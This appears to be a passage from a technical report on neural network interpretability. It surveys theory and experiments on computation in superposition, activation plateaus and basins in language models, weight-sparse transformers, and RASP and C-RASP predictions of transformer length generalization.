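Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the framework from single gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one, and found that the number that fit depends on total parameter count, not neuron count. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) reported that Apollo's calculations for several layers underestimated the errors, which grow uncontrollably. In its corrected construction, the main error is signal from active circuits leaking into inactive ones, and each small circuit can use only a small fraction of the large network's neurons.

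### How many features can a layer compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound by counting. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, with the choice of list encoded in its parameters. Even if the set of ANDs is fixed, there are m′! orders, and each needs a different setting of the parameters. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has about d² parameters. If each has a constant number of bits and the number of layers is constant, then d must be at least of order

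√(m′ log m′)

For 499,500 outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 8.7 million bits, roughly what a single 1,045 × 1,045 matrix of 8-bit numbers can store. The bound applies to any activation function, and it still holds if the network makes some errors, as long as the network is right on more than half of a specified set of test inputs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound is weaker, of order m′ bits when errors are allowed.

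The bound implies that d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d such outputs. By contrast, the number of sparse features that d dimensions can store grows exponentially with d, and no earlier result had ruled out that networks could compute as many.

Universal AND is consistent with the bound, even though its width grows only as a power of log m. Shi and colleagues give two reasons. It is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify an arbitrary list of ANDs. The readouts, which differ for every pair, also lie outside the layer whose neurons the theorem counts. A trained network that needs particular ANDs in particular places has to store that choice in its weights.

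### Feature channel coding

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the bound, using about √m′ log m′ neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) turned the central idea into feature channel coding, a theory of how trained networks compute. Each gate has a small set of neurons, called its code, and the weights send all the gate's inputs to that set. Every neuron in the code then computes the gate separately.

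In their example, the gate x₃ AND x₆ has the code {4, 10}. Columns 3 and 6 of the weight matrix are therefore identical, with 1s in rows 4 and 10 and 0s elsewhere. If both inputs are on, neurons 4 and 10 each compute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only x₃ is on, they each compute 0.

Suppose another gate, x₂ AND x₄, has the code {4, 7}. If x₂ and x₃ are on, neither gate should be active, but neuron 4 receives two 1s and outputs 1. Neurons 7 and 10 stay at 0, so each gate's average is 1/2. With longer codes, one shared neuron changes the average less, and a later threshold can remove the remaining noise. In Adler and Shavit's networks, a code has about log m′ neurons, far fewer than the √d in Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layers. Each neuron then collects errors from fewer features, so about √m′ neurons are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

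The universal AND construction, by contrast, assigns codes to inputs, so each feature has one random set of neurons that it uses in every pair. Adler and Shavit recommend this for inputs that feed many gates, and recommend assigning codes to gates when inputs feed at most about m′^¼ of them. With gate codes, two features that feed the same gate should share many more neurons in the weights than expected by chance, whereas with input codes the overlap should be at chance level. Finding only chance overlap where a network computes specific ANDs of inputs that each feed few gates would count against feature channel coding.

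### The interference floor

The total squared overlap of F unit directions in d dimensions is at least F(F − d)/d, and the same lower bound holds for the squared interference in any linear readout of F features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof.

Let Mᵢⱼ be the readout of feature i when only feature j is on, and scale each readout so that Mᵢᵢ = 1. The F × F matrix M has rank at most d, because all the information passes through d dimensions. It therefore has at most d nonzero singular values σ₁, …, σ_d. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is F, and the trace of a matrix is never more than the sum of its singular values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

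F² ≤ (σ₁ + … + σ_d)² ≤ d (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) = d Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ²

The diagonal contributes F to the last sum, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least F²/d − F. There are F(F − 1) of them, and their average is at least

W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For F = 16,384 and d = 2,304, this is 14,080 / 37,746,432, or about 0.00037. The typical interference from one active feature is the square root of this, about 0.019. Increasing F hardly changes the interference, which can never exceed 1/√2,304, or about 0.021. The number of active features matters more. If 50 are on and their contributions have random signs, the typical error is 0.019 × √50, or about 0.14. Around two of the 16,000 or so inactive features would then have readouts above 1/2 by chance.

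### Predictions and what would refute them

If a network computes Boolean circuits in this way, its features should be on or off along nearly orthogonal directions. Readouts of a feature should cluster near 0 and near 1, with a gap between them. Finding that gradual changes in a feature's strength cause gradual changes in the network's behavior across the whole range would refute this, as would finding a feature that the network needs two or more dimensions to represent. Strong overlap between the directions of features that are often on together would also count against it, because the proofs require interference to stay small on every sparse input.

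Applying the interference floor to a real network assumes that later layers read features linearly. If a network were shown to use F features with error below the floor, its readout would have to be nonlinear. Being close to the floor is not evidence that a network is well organized. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come within 0.05% of it, while 40 released dictionaries, mostly from SAEs, were between 0.55% and 20% above it. A code that repeats the same d perpendicular directions several times meets the floor exactly, even though no readout can distinguish features that share a direction.

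For an MLP with 2,304 neurons, the cap on computed features is about 475,000 (d²/log₂ d) times an unknown constant. The cap applies to a real network only if the network computes an arbitrary list of gates at constant precision. Researchers could test this assumption by comparing MLPs of different widths. If the number of features that the MLPs compute and later layers use grows much faster than d²/log d, the assumption is false. For example, the features might follow a regular pattern that takes few bits to describe, as universal AND does. Features that a probe can detect but the network doesn't use are not evidence either way.

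If a network corrects errors, its output should be more sensitive to pushes along single feature directions than along mixtures of them, and small pushes in any direction should have almost no effect. For example, in a network whose correction layers erase changes below 1/3, pushing the activation vector a distance of 0.7 along the direction of one inactive feature raises that feature's readout by 0.7, and rounding turns the feature on. A push of the same size along an equal mixture of 100 nearly orthogonal feature directions changes each readout by only 0.07, and rounding removes the change. If the tested directions are the network's own features, equal sensitivity to both kinds of push, or a response proportional to even the smallest push, would refute this kind of error correction. Hänni and colleagues cite flat regions around the activations of GPT-2 small as weak evidence for such error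 correction.

All of these constructions use MLPs, so the theory doesn't cover how attention moves features between positions. It also assumes Boolean features, and Hänni and colleagues consider it plausible that real networks use continuous features, or features that are on much of the time. Frequently active features are especially hard for Adler and Shavit's construction. Its basic version allows two active inputs, and allowing v of them increases the network's size by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m. For v = 20, v2ᵛ alone is about 21 million.

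## Whether trained networks compute Boolean circuits in superposition

The constructions above use hand-chosen weights. Gradient descent might never find such weights, even where they would work well, so the theory needs evidence from trained networks. Researchers began with networks small enough to analyze completely and later turned to language models.

### Networks trained on Boolean formulas

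Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a formula that joins eight clauses with OR, such as (x₃ AND x₁₁) and (x₉ AND x₁₃). Each variable appears once. The hidden weights look random until they are sorted. Among the neurons with positive output weights, which push the answer towards "true", the two inputs of a clause have almost identical weights. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Feature channel coding predicts this overlap because both inputs feed the same gate. The neurons with negative output weights respond when only one variable of a clause is on, and they push the answer towards "false".

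Adler and colleagues recovered the formula from the weights alone by pairing each input with the input whose absolute weights correlated best with its own. This almost always found every clause when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

They then used clauses of four variables, drawn from 32 inputs. For each clause, they counted the matching neurons, meaning those that push towards "true" and have positive weights on all four of its variables. A network with 64 neurons and four clauses had 14 matching neurons per clause. Random signs would give about two, since about half of the 64 neurons push towards "true" and one in 16 of those would be positive on all four variables. Longer formulas had fewer matching neurons per clause, because each neuron has positive weights on only about half of the inputs. With k clauses, j neurons can provide about 2j/k matches per clause.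 The networks began to make errors when the count fell below about two, which happened once there were roughly as many clauses as neurons.

The codes are therefore real, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition. They add that networks can handle many more clauses when each has only two variables. Even then, the task is easier than the one in the theory, because a network with a single output doesn't have to output which clause is true.

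### Universal AND after training

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. A typical network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Every neuron in the trained networks had a sizeable weight for every input, whereas most weights are zero in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Each neuron's weights took two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

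To see how this computes x₁ AND x₂, sort the neurons by the signs of their weights for the two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, their activations are:

| Inputs on | Both weights positive (A) | Only x₁ positive (B₁) | Only x₂ positive (B₂) | Both negative (C) | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
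| x₂ only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A third active input adds noise to every neuron. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over the neurons in each group, and even the smallest group has about 60. Hänni and colleagues' readout for random Gaussian weights is nearly the same, so training produced something close to their dense, random construction.

Newgas estimates that with m inputs, s of them active, and d neurons, the variance of the readout error is of order s²/d for the dense solution and s/(√d log²m) for the sparse construction. The sparse construction's variance is larger when s is small and d is large. Hänni and colleagues made the connections sparse to limit the noise in each neuron, which made the error easier to bound. But the comparison is not very informative for networks of this size, with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, because their construction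 would not be sparse either. The connection probability in their proof, log²m/√d, would be 0.67 with natural logarithms and above 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Two further results limit what the experiment shows about learning. Random weights support similar readouts, and the two-valued weights improved the loss over them by only a constant factor. With about ten or more active inputs, training also began to settle on poorer solutions, such as 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which isn't an AND.

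### The compressed-computation dispute

A toy model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 seemed to be a clearer case. It takes 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and must output the ReLU of each using only 50 neurons. The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, which suggested that it was computing all 100 functions with 50 neurons.

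Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the way the model handles its inputs. The model stores input i along a random direction eᵢ in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and reads output i along the same direction. The stream also carries the inputs past the MLP, so output i picks up a little of every other input. Since the training target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), the MLP has to supply

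ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Mᵢⱼ = −eᵢ · eⱼ for different inputs and Mᵢᵢ = 0. The second term is a linear mixture of the other inputs, which nobody had intended as part of the task.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. To test whether M had only helped training find a good solution, they also took a network trained with M and continued its training without it. Its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious strategy. They then replaced M with random matrices whose entries varied in magnitude from one matrix to another. The loss was lowest when the entries were typically about 0.03, which is also the typical overlap of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

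A linear analogy suggests how the mixture can lower the loss. Suppose a network must pass on two directions of strength 1 but has room for only one. Whichever it drops, the squared error is 1. If a mixing term changes the strengths to 1.3 and 0.7, the network can drop the weaker direction, and the squared error is only 0.49. In the trained model, the neurons lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M has positive eigenvalues, as the analogy suggests. The explanation is incomplete, because a network that Bhagat and colleagues built by factorizing M did not reach the trained loss. Shi and colleagues also point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the result at M = 0 removes the original reason to think the model computes in superposition.

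### Why the choice of loss matters

Removing the mixing term allows a clean test, and the outcome depends on how training penalizes errors. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the 50-neuron network without the residual connection, with two inputs active on average. Under the usual squared error (L² loss), it learned half of the 100 functions and none of the rest. Under the fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss), it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features divided by its mean, which is lower when the error is spread more evenly, was 0.999 for L² and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8.

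This is because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. An ignored input produces one large error whenever it is active, whereas an input with shared neurons adds a small error to many other outputs. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. If errors are raised to the fourth power instead, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so sharing becomes worthwhile. Language models are trained on cross-entropy instead, so we can't tell from the toy model whether their training also favors sharing.

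The L⁴ network is simple enough to describe almost completely. Each input has large weights, around 0.34, on a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and weights of about −0.02 on the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, so they approximately undo the encoding. To check that the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one input produces onto another input's codeword. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the second input's output was then the strongest.

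They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for the obvious strategy. Codewords designed by hand worked just as well if they overlapped as little as possible. The best of these used five neurons per input and every neuron equally, and reached 1.12 times the trained loss, compared with 1.67 times for similar codewords without minimized overlaps.

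This is the strongest evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the codewords resemble the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues. But the functions are continuous rather than Boolean, and the network has one layer and no error correction. It also limits leakage by making every output too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss in networks of 50 to 400 neurons with twice as many features as neurons. For each network, they calculated how many features can be active before a linear threshold rule must fail for at least one of them. Under L² this limit was close to 1 at every width. Under L⁴ it rose with width from 4.5 to 10.5, compared with 3.2 to 8.9 for random codes. The advantage over random codes shrank from 42% to 18%, so most of this capacity doesn't depend on training the code.

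### Activation plateaus in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check its codewords directly. They can still test the two predictions about error correction, which are that small perturbations to the activations have almost no effect and that larger ones have more effect along the direction of a single feature than along a mixture of features.

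The first prediction holds. When researchers move an activation slightly in the residual stream, later layers barely change, and beyond some distance they change quickly. Heimersheim and others call the flat region an activation plateau. To test the second prediction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of the plateau's edge. They started from 30 short texts and worked mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B:

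1. Take the activation at the last token in layer 2 and rotate it towards a chosen direction by an angle α, keeping its length fixed.
2. Let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the activation in the second-to-last layer has moved.
3. Record the smallest angle at which the median movement across the texts exceeds a set threshold.
4. Repeat this for two directions separately, then for mixtures of them.

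Their best candidates for features were contrastive directions, each the difference between average activations on two matched sets of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". If α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which the two pure directions reach the threshold, they describe the mixtures by

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where φ runs from 0° for the first direction to 90° for the second. The exponent p is the only number left to fit. If the two pure directions have the same threshold, an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. For p = 2 this factor is 1, so only the size of the push matters. As p grows without limit, the factor approaches 1.41, and each direction has its own independent threshold. For a direction that separates wealth from poverty and one that separates the genders, p was 2.40. An equal mixture therefore needed a push about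 6% larger than the pure directions did.

### Why p = 2 cannot favor features

Behind this fit is a model in which the network's response to a push v depends on the sum

Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ

over feature directions fᵢ with sensitivities wᵢ. When p = 2, the sum equals vᵀAv for a single matrix A = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ. In d dimensions this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't single out more than d directions.

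For three equally sensitive features 120° apart in a plane, the sum of squares is the same in every direction, so it can't distinguish the features from other directions. A push of length 1 along the first feature gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, and a push at right angles to it, which matches no feature, gives 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. Unequal sensitivities don't help, because a mixture of two sensitive features then gives a larger sum than the least sensitive feature does on its own. A sum of pth powers with p above 2 can favor individual features. For two perpendicular features of equal sensitivity, this sum is 1 along either feature and only 2^(1 − p/2) along an equal mixture.

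### The measured exponents

For Gemma-2-9B, the exponents were:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| differences between unmatched texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| greatest variance (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
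| random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The most demanding control uses differences between unmatched texts, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim constructed like the contrastive directions but from randomly paired texts that share no concept. A p near 2 for these directions means that averaging activation differences is not enough to produce the effect. The contrastive result also held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Mean p was between 2.24 and 2.63 across all models and variations of the method.

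These exponents are closer to 2 than one would expect if each feature had its own threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their directions only approximate the true features. When they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.0. In a small denoising network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for those features. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values for the language models. This makes a higher true exponent plausible, but the small network has two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function, so we can't infer the exponent for Gemma's real features from it.

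### Other explanations for the exponent

A high p does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also suggest another possible explanation for the plateaus, in which natural activations occupy a small part of the space and later layers pull nearby points back into it without correcting individual features.

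Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, provide evidence for attraction of this kind. They moved activations around circles centered on the origin and measured how quickly the output of later layers changed. The output changed slowly around natural activations, in regions they call basins, and quickly between one natural activation and another. Pairs of synthetic activations with matching statistics usually shared a single basin. The height of the barrier between two activations distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

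Some basins correspond to recognizable properties. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text each occupied a basin, and the English one was the largest. The basins also helped with steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. When Finlayson and colleagues steered English web text towards Chinese with the best fixed strength, the most likely next token was non-Chinese in 8.2% of cases. This fell to 6.6% when they chose the strength separately for each activation, to move that activation to the bottom of the neighboring basin.

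Basins could produce a p above 2 without any Boolean gates. A push towards Chinese may cross into the Chinese basin, while an equally large push halfway between Chinese and some other property may stay in the original basin. But a network that rounds each feature to 0 or 1 would also have basins, one for each combination of features. Synthetic activations in which no single feature is strong would all round to the same state, so they would share a basin, as Finlayson and colleagues observed. Researchers could try to distinguish rounding from attraction towards natural activations by pushing activations towards combinations of features that never occur in natural text. Those combinations should have basins only if the network rounds.

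### Interference in SAE dictionaries

The arrangement of feature directions in real models is another possible source of evidence. Borobia and colleagues compared 40 released matrices (24 SAE decoders and 16 from the MLPs of a hybrid model) with the interference floor. The ratio of the least possible interference to the floor ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018 for these matrices and from 1.0000 to 1.0005 for random directions, so closeness to the floor does not indicate learned structure.

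What the ratio measures is how evenly the directions fill the space. The leverage hᵢ of feature i is a number between 0 and 1 that is low when other features crowd its direction. The leverages of F features in d dimensions add up to d, and the least possible interference is

Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − F

Three features 120° apart in a plane each have a leverage of 2/3, so the interference is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, which equals the floor. If two of the features share one direction and the third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the interference is 2, a third above the floor.

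So the directions in the released matrices are crowded in some places and sparse in others. To check whether this is a side effect of training an SAE, Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained with the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. In all ten layers, the SAEs for the random copy were closer to the floor, at 1.0038 to 1.0065. The crowding therefore depends on what the model has learned, at least in this pair of models. This is a mild warning for the theory, whose constructions assume random, evenly spread directions. However, SAE latents are not necessarily the model's features, and even latents that never activate affect the leverages.

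### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

If superposition makes circuits hard to read, discouraging it should make them easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily help compute many features.

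They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing every activation outside the circuit with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. When they removed only the circuit, performance dropped severely.

One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Its first MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive for one type of mark and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activation to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

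Another circuit decides whether a list should close with one bracket or two. Like the letter-counting head at the start of this report, one attention head has nearly equal weights, and it averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. A second head applies a threshold to the result. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The model did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The strength of the averaged signal carries the information, so treating the feature as a bit would miss the cause of the error. They report that other features also carry information in their strength.

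*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret many of these models' nonzero weights one at a time, far more often than in ordinary models. However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also serve other functions. The results are consistent with the view that ordinary models rely on superposition, but they don't establish it, because removing most of a network's weights would simplify its circuits whether or not ordinary models use superposition.

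### Which predictions have survived

The predictions about error correction have the most support. Language models resist small perturbations to their activations and are somewhat more sensitive to likely features than to mixtures of them, although attraction towards natural activations could explain both results. Channel codes do appear in small networks trained on formulas. The prediction that features are either on or off has less support, because the bracket circuit depends on a graded quantity even in a model trained to avoid superposition.

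The central claim, that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, has support only from toy models. The clearest case has 100 functions and 50 neurons. The proposed cap on computed features is d²/log₂ d times an unknown constant, where d is the number of neurons. For 50 neurons, d²/log₂ d is about 443, so 100 functions are too few to test the cap. To show the same in a language model, researchers would have to find an MLP that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and use causal interventions to confirm that later layers depend on those functions.

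## RASP programs and the prediction of length generalization

Unlike the Boolean constructions, RASP covers attention as well as MLPs. Because one RASP program works for every input length, RASP also makes it possible to predict whether a transformer trained on short inputs will stay correct on longer ones.

### Select, aggregate and element-wise operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, built the language around variables that hold one value per position. A program starts with two of them, the tokens and their positions (called indices), and makes new ones with three operations:

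- An element-wise operation computes a value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.
- "Select" compares every pair of positions and records which pairs satisfy a condition. The resulting table of trues and falses corresponds to a head's attention pattern.
- "Aggregate" takes such a table and a variable and, at each position, averages the variable over the selected positions. Together with "select", it corresponds to one attention head.

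The letter-counting example takes four lines:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
share_a = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
share_b = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
more_a = share_a > share_b
```

The first line compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so it selects them all. On the input "a a b a b", the second line averages 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and gets 3/5, the third gets 2/5, and the fourth returns true. Both averages use the same selection, so one attention head can compute them, as in the hand-built transformer.

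A RASP program gives an upper limit on the layers and heads that a task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their programs called for on eight tasks, and the best network exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. Removing one of the two layers cut average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1% for reversing a string, but made almost no difference for sorting. The one-layer sorting network had nearly uniform attention and had apparently learned to count how often each letter of its small alphabet occurred, which is enough to write out the sorted string. The RASP program for sorting was valid, but this network used a different method.

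### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then converts each element-wise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and arranges these in layers so that every result is computed before a later block uses it. Finally, it assigns each variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices.

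The geometry inside a subspace depends on the type of variable it holds. A categorical variable gets one orthogonal direction for each possible value, while a numerical variable gets a single direction and its value is the coordinate along it. If positions are categorical, position 3 is √2 away from both position 4 and position 40. If they are numerical, the distances are 1 and 37. One compiled program computes the share of tokens so far that are x, using a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the share.

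Trained networks need not reserve a subspace for every variable, because doing so is wasteful. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions by freezing the original weights and training only a matrix that maps between the original residual stream and a smaller one. The program that computes the share of x's still worked with six dimensions. In a version with eight, the network dropped unneeded tokens and stored the position values in overlapping directions.

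A compiled sorting program changed more under compression. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. The compiler had given each target position its own direction, but the compressed network stored the target position as a number along one direction. A RASP program therefore predicts feature geometry only when combined with an assumption about encoding. Finding the positions along a line rather than at right angles would refute the assumption of a categorical encoding, but it would not rule out that the network implements the program.

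### What the dialects permit

The original RASP is too permissive to predict what transformers learn. Its element-wise operations can be any function, and it has a built-in operation, "selector_width", that counts selected positions. The parity task, which asks whether a string has an even number of a's, then takes one line:

```
even = selector_width(select(tokens, "a", ==)) % 2 == 0
```

But transformers that learn parity on short strings are known to fail on longer ones. Later RASP dialects remove operations that a transformer of fixed size can't perform on inputs of every length.

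| Dialect | What it permits | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | any element-wise function, any comparison of positions | parity | |
| RASP-L | no floating-point or unbounded numbers, few operations on positions | copying a string of distinct tokens | parity |
| C-RASP | counting, and comparing counts | more a's than b's | parity |
| C-RASP with local and periodic operations | also counts within a fixed window, and position modulo a constant | whether the previous letter was an a | parity |
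| C-RASP₊ | comparing counts only with constants | at least three a's | more a's than b's |

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, matters most here. Its central operation, #φ, counts the positions up to and including the current one at which φ is true. Programs can add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program for balanced brackets, which amounts to two rules:

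```
V = #"[" < #"]"
D = (#V = 0) and (#"[" = #"]")
```

V is true at each position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, and D accepts if V was never true and the totals match. The string "[ ] ] [" has two brackets of each kind, but V is true at the third position, so the program rejects it.

No C-RASP program can compute parity or find the most recent letter that isn't filler. The second task, known as flip-flop, depends on order in a way that counts don't capture.

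*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that C-RASP is exactly as powerful as a transformer without position encodings that rounds its numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. If attention rounds too, the transformer's power drops to that of C-RASP₊, which can't compare two counts. This is consistent with the letter-counting head's failure in 16-bit arithmetic, where it could not distinguish 501 a's from 500 b's.

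### The conjecture and its idealized learner

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L and the conjecture that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The paper says that RASP-L's restrictions on positions may not be the best ones. In 2025, Huang, Yang and colleagues made the conjecture precise by replacing RASP-L with C-RASP and proving a theorem about an idealized learner.

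Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) summarize how this learner works in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*. For each length n, it considers finite-precision transformers in which interactions between positions depend only on the distance between them, and position-specific interactions vanish beyond some distance. From those that fit all the training data up to length n, it picks one with a low complexity penalty. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer also gets longer inputs right once n is large enough.

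The guarantee has two versions. Plain C-RASP applies to transformers without position encodings, which get information about order only from the rule that each token attends to earlier ones. C-RASP with local and periodic operations applies to transformers with absolute position encodings, which add a separate vector for each position. For transformers with rotary encodings, common in current language models, C-RASP with these operations has been proved able to express what they compute at fixed precision. That result supports predictions of failure but doesn't give the same guarantee of success.

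Unlike the idealized learner, gradient descent uses only a sample of the inputs, doesn't search all transformers that fit them, and isn't explicitly biased toward solutions that work at every length. Applying results about the idealized learner to real training assumes that the two behave alike despite these differences, an assumption that experiments can test.

### How many layers a task needs

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang tested a prediction about depth. The depth of a C-RASP program is the number of counts nested inside one another, and by their theorem it equals the number of transformer layers required.

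Their task uses strings of alternating blocks, such as "aabba", which has three. At each position, the network must predict which symbols could come next, and for that it has to know whether the last block has begun. With three blocks, one level of counting is enough: the third block has begun if the current letter is an a and there has been at least one b. With four, the program has to check that the current letter is a b and that some earlier a came after a b:

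```
b and #(a and #b >= 1) >= 1
```

This is a count within a count. In general, a program of depth k can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3.

The proof removes one level of nesting at a time. It represents each prefix of a string as a point in the plane whose coordinates are its number of a's and its number of b's. An innermost comparison, such as 2#a ≤ 3#b, splits the plane along a line. A large enough plane contains a large rectangle that none of these lines crosses, so each innermost comparison has a constant value inside it. We can replace those comparisons with constants by fixing the parts of the string that lead into and out of the rectangle, which gives a program with one level less. At depth 1, the program can no longer detect the order of letters inside the rectangle. Swapping a run of a's with a run of b's there changes the number of blocks but not the program's answer, so the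 program must be wrong about one of the two strings.

In the experiment, transformers without position encodings were trained on strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested on strings of up to 400. A string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

| Layers | Most blocks the theory allows | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with one more block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 51 |
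| 3 | 5 | 100 | 37 |
| 4 | 6 | 100 | 49 |
| 5 | 7 | 100 | 75 |
| 6 | 8 | 95 | 66 |
| 7 | 9 | 95 | 77 |
| 8 | 10 | 96 | 31 |
| 9 | 11 | 96 | 27 |
| 10 | 12 | 62 | not tested |

For the first nine depths, the drop occurs where the theory predicts. The theorem rules out a solution that is exact at every length but allows one that is often right up to 400 letters, so the 75% and 77% in the last column are consistent with it. The ten-layer network fails differently, because a program exists but training didn't find a reliable solution. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang suggest that width, the variety of the data and the difficulty of training deep networks may also matter.

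### Regular languages inside and outside C-RASP

A broader test requires many tasks that researchers can sort before any training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, has a C-RASP program. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, an algebraic description of how strings change the machine's state.

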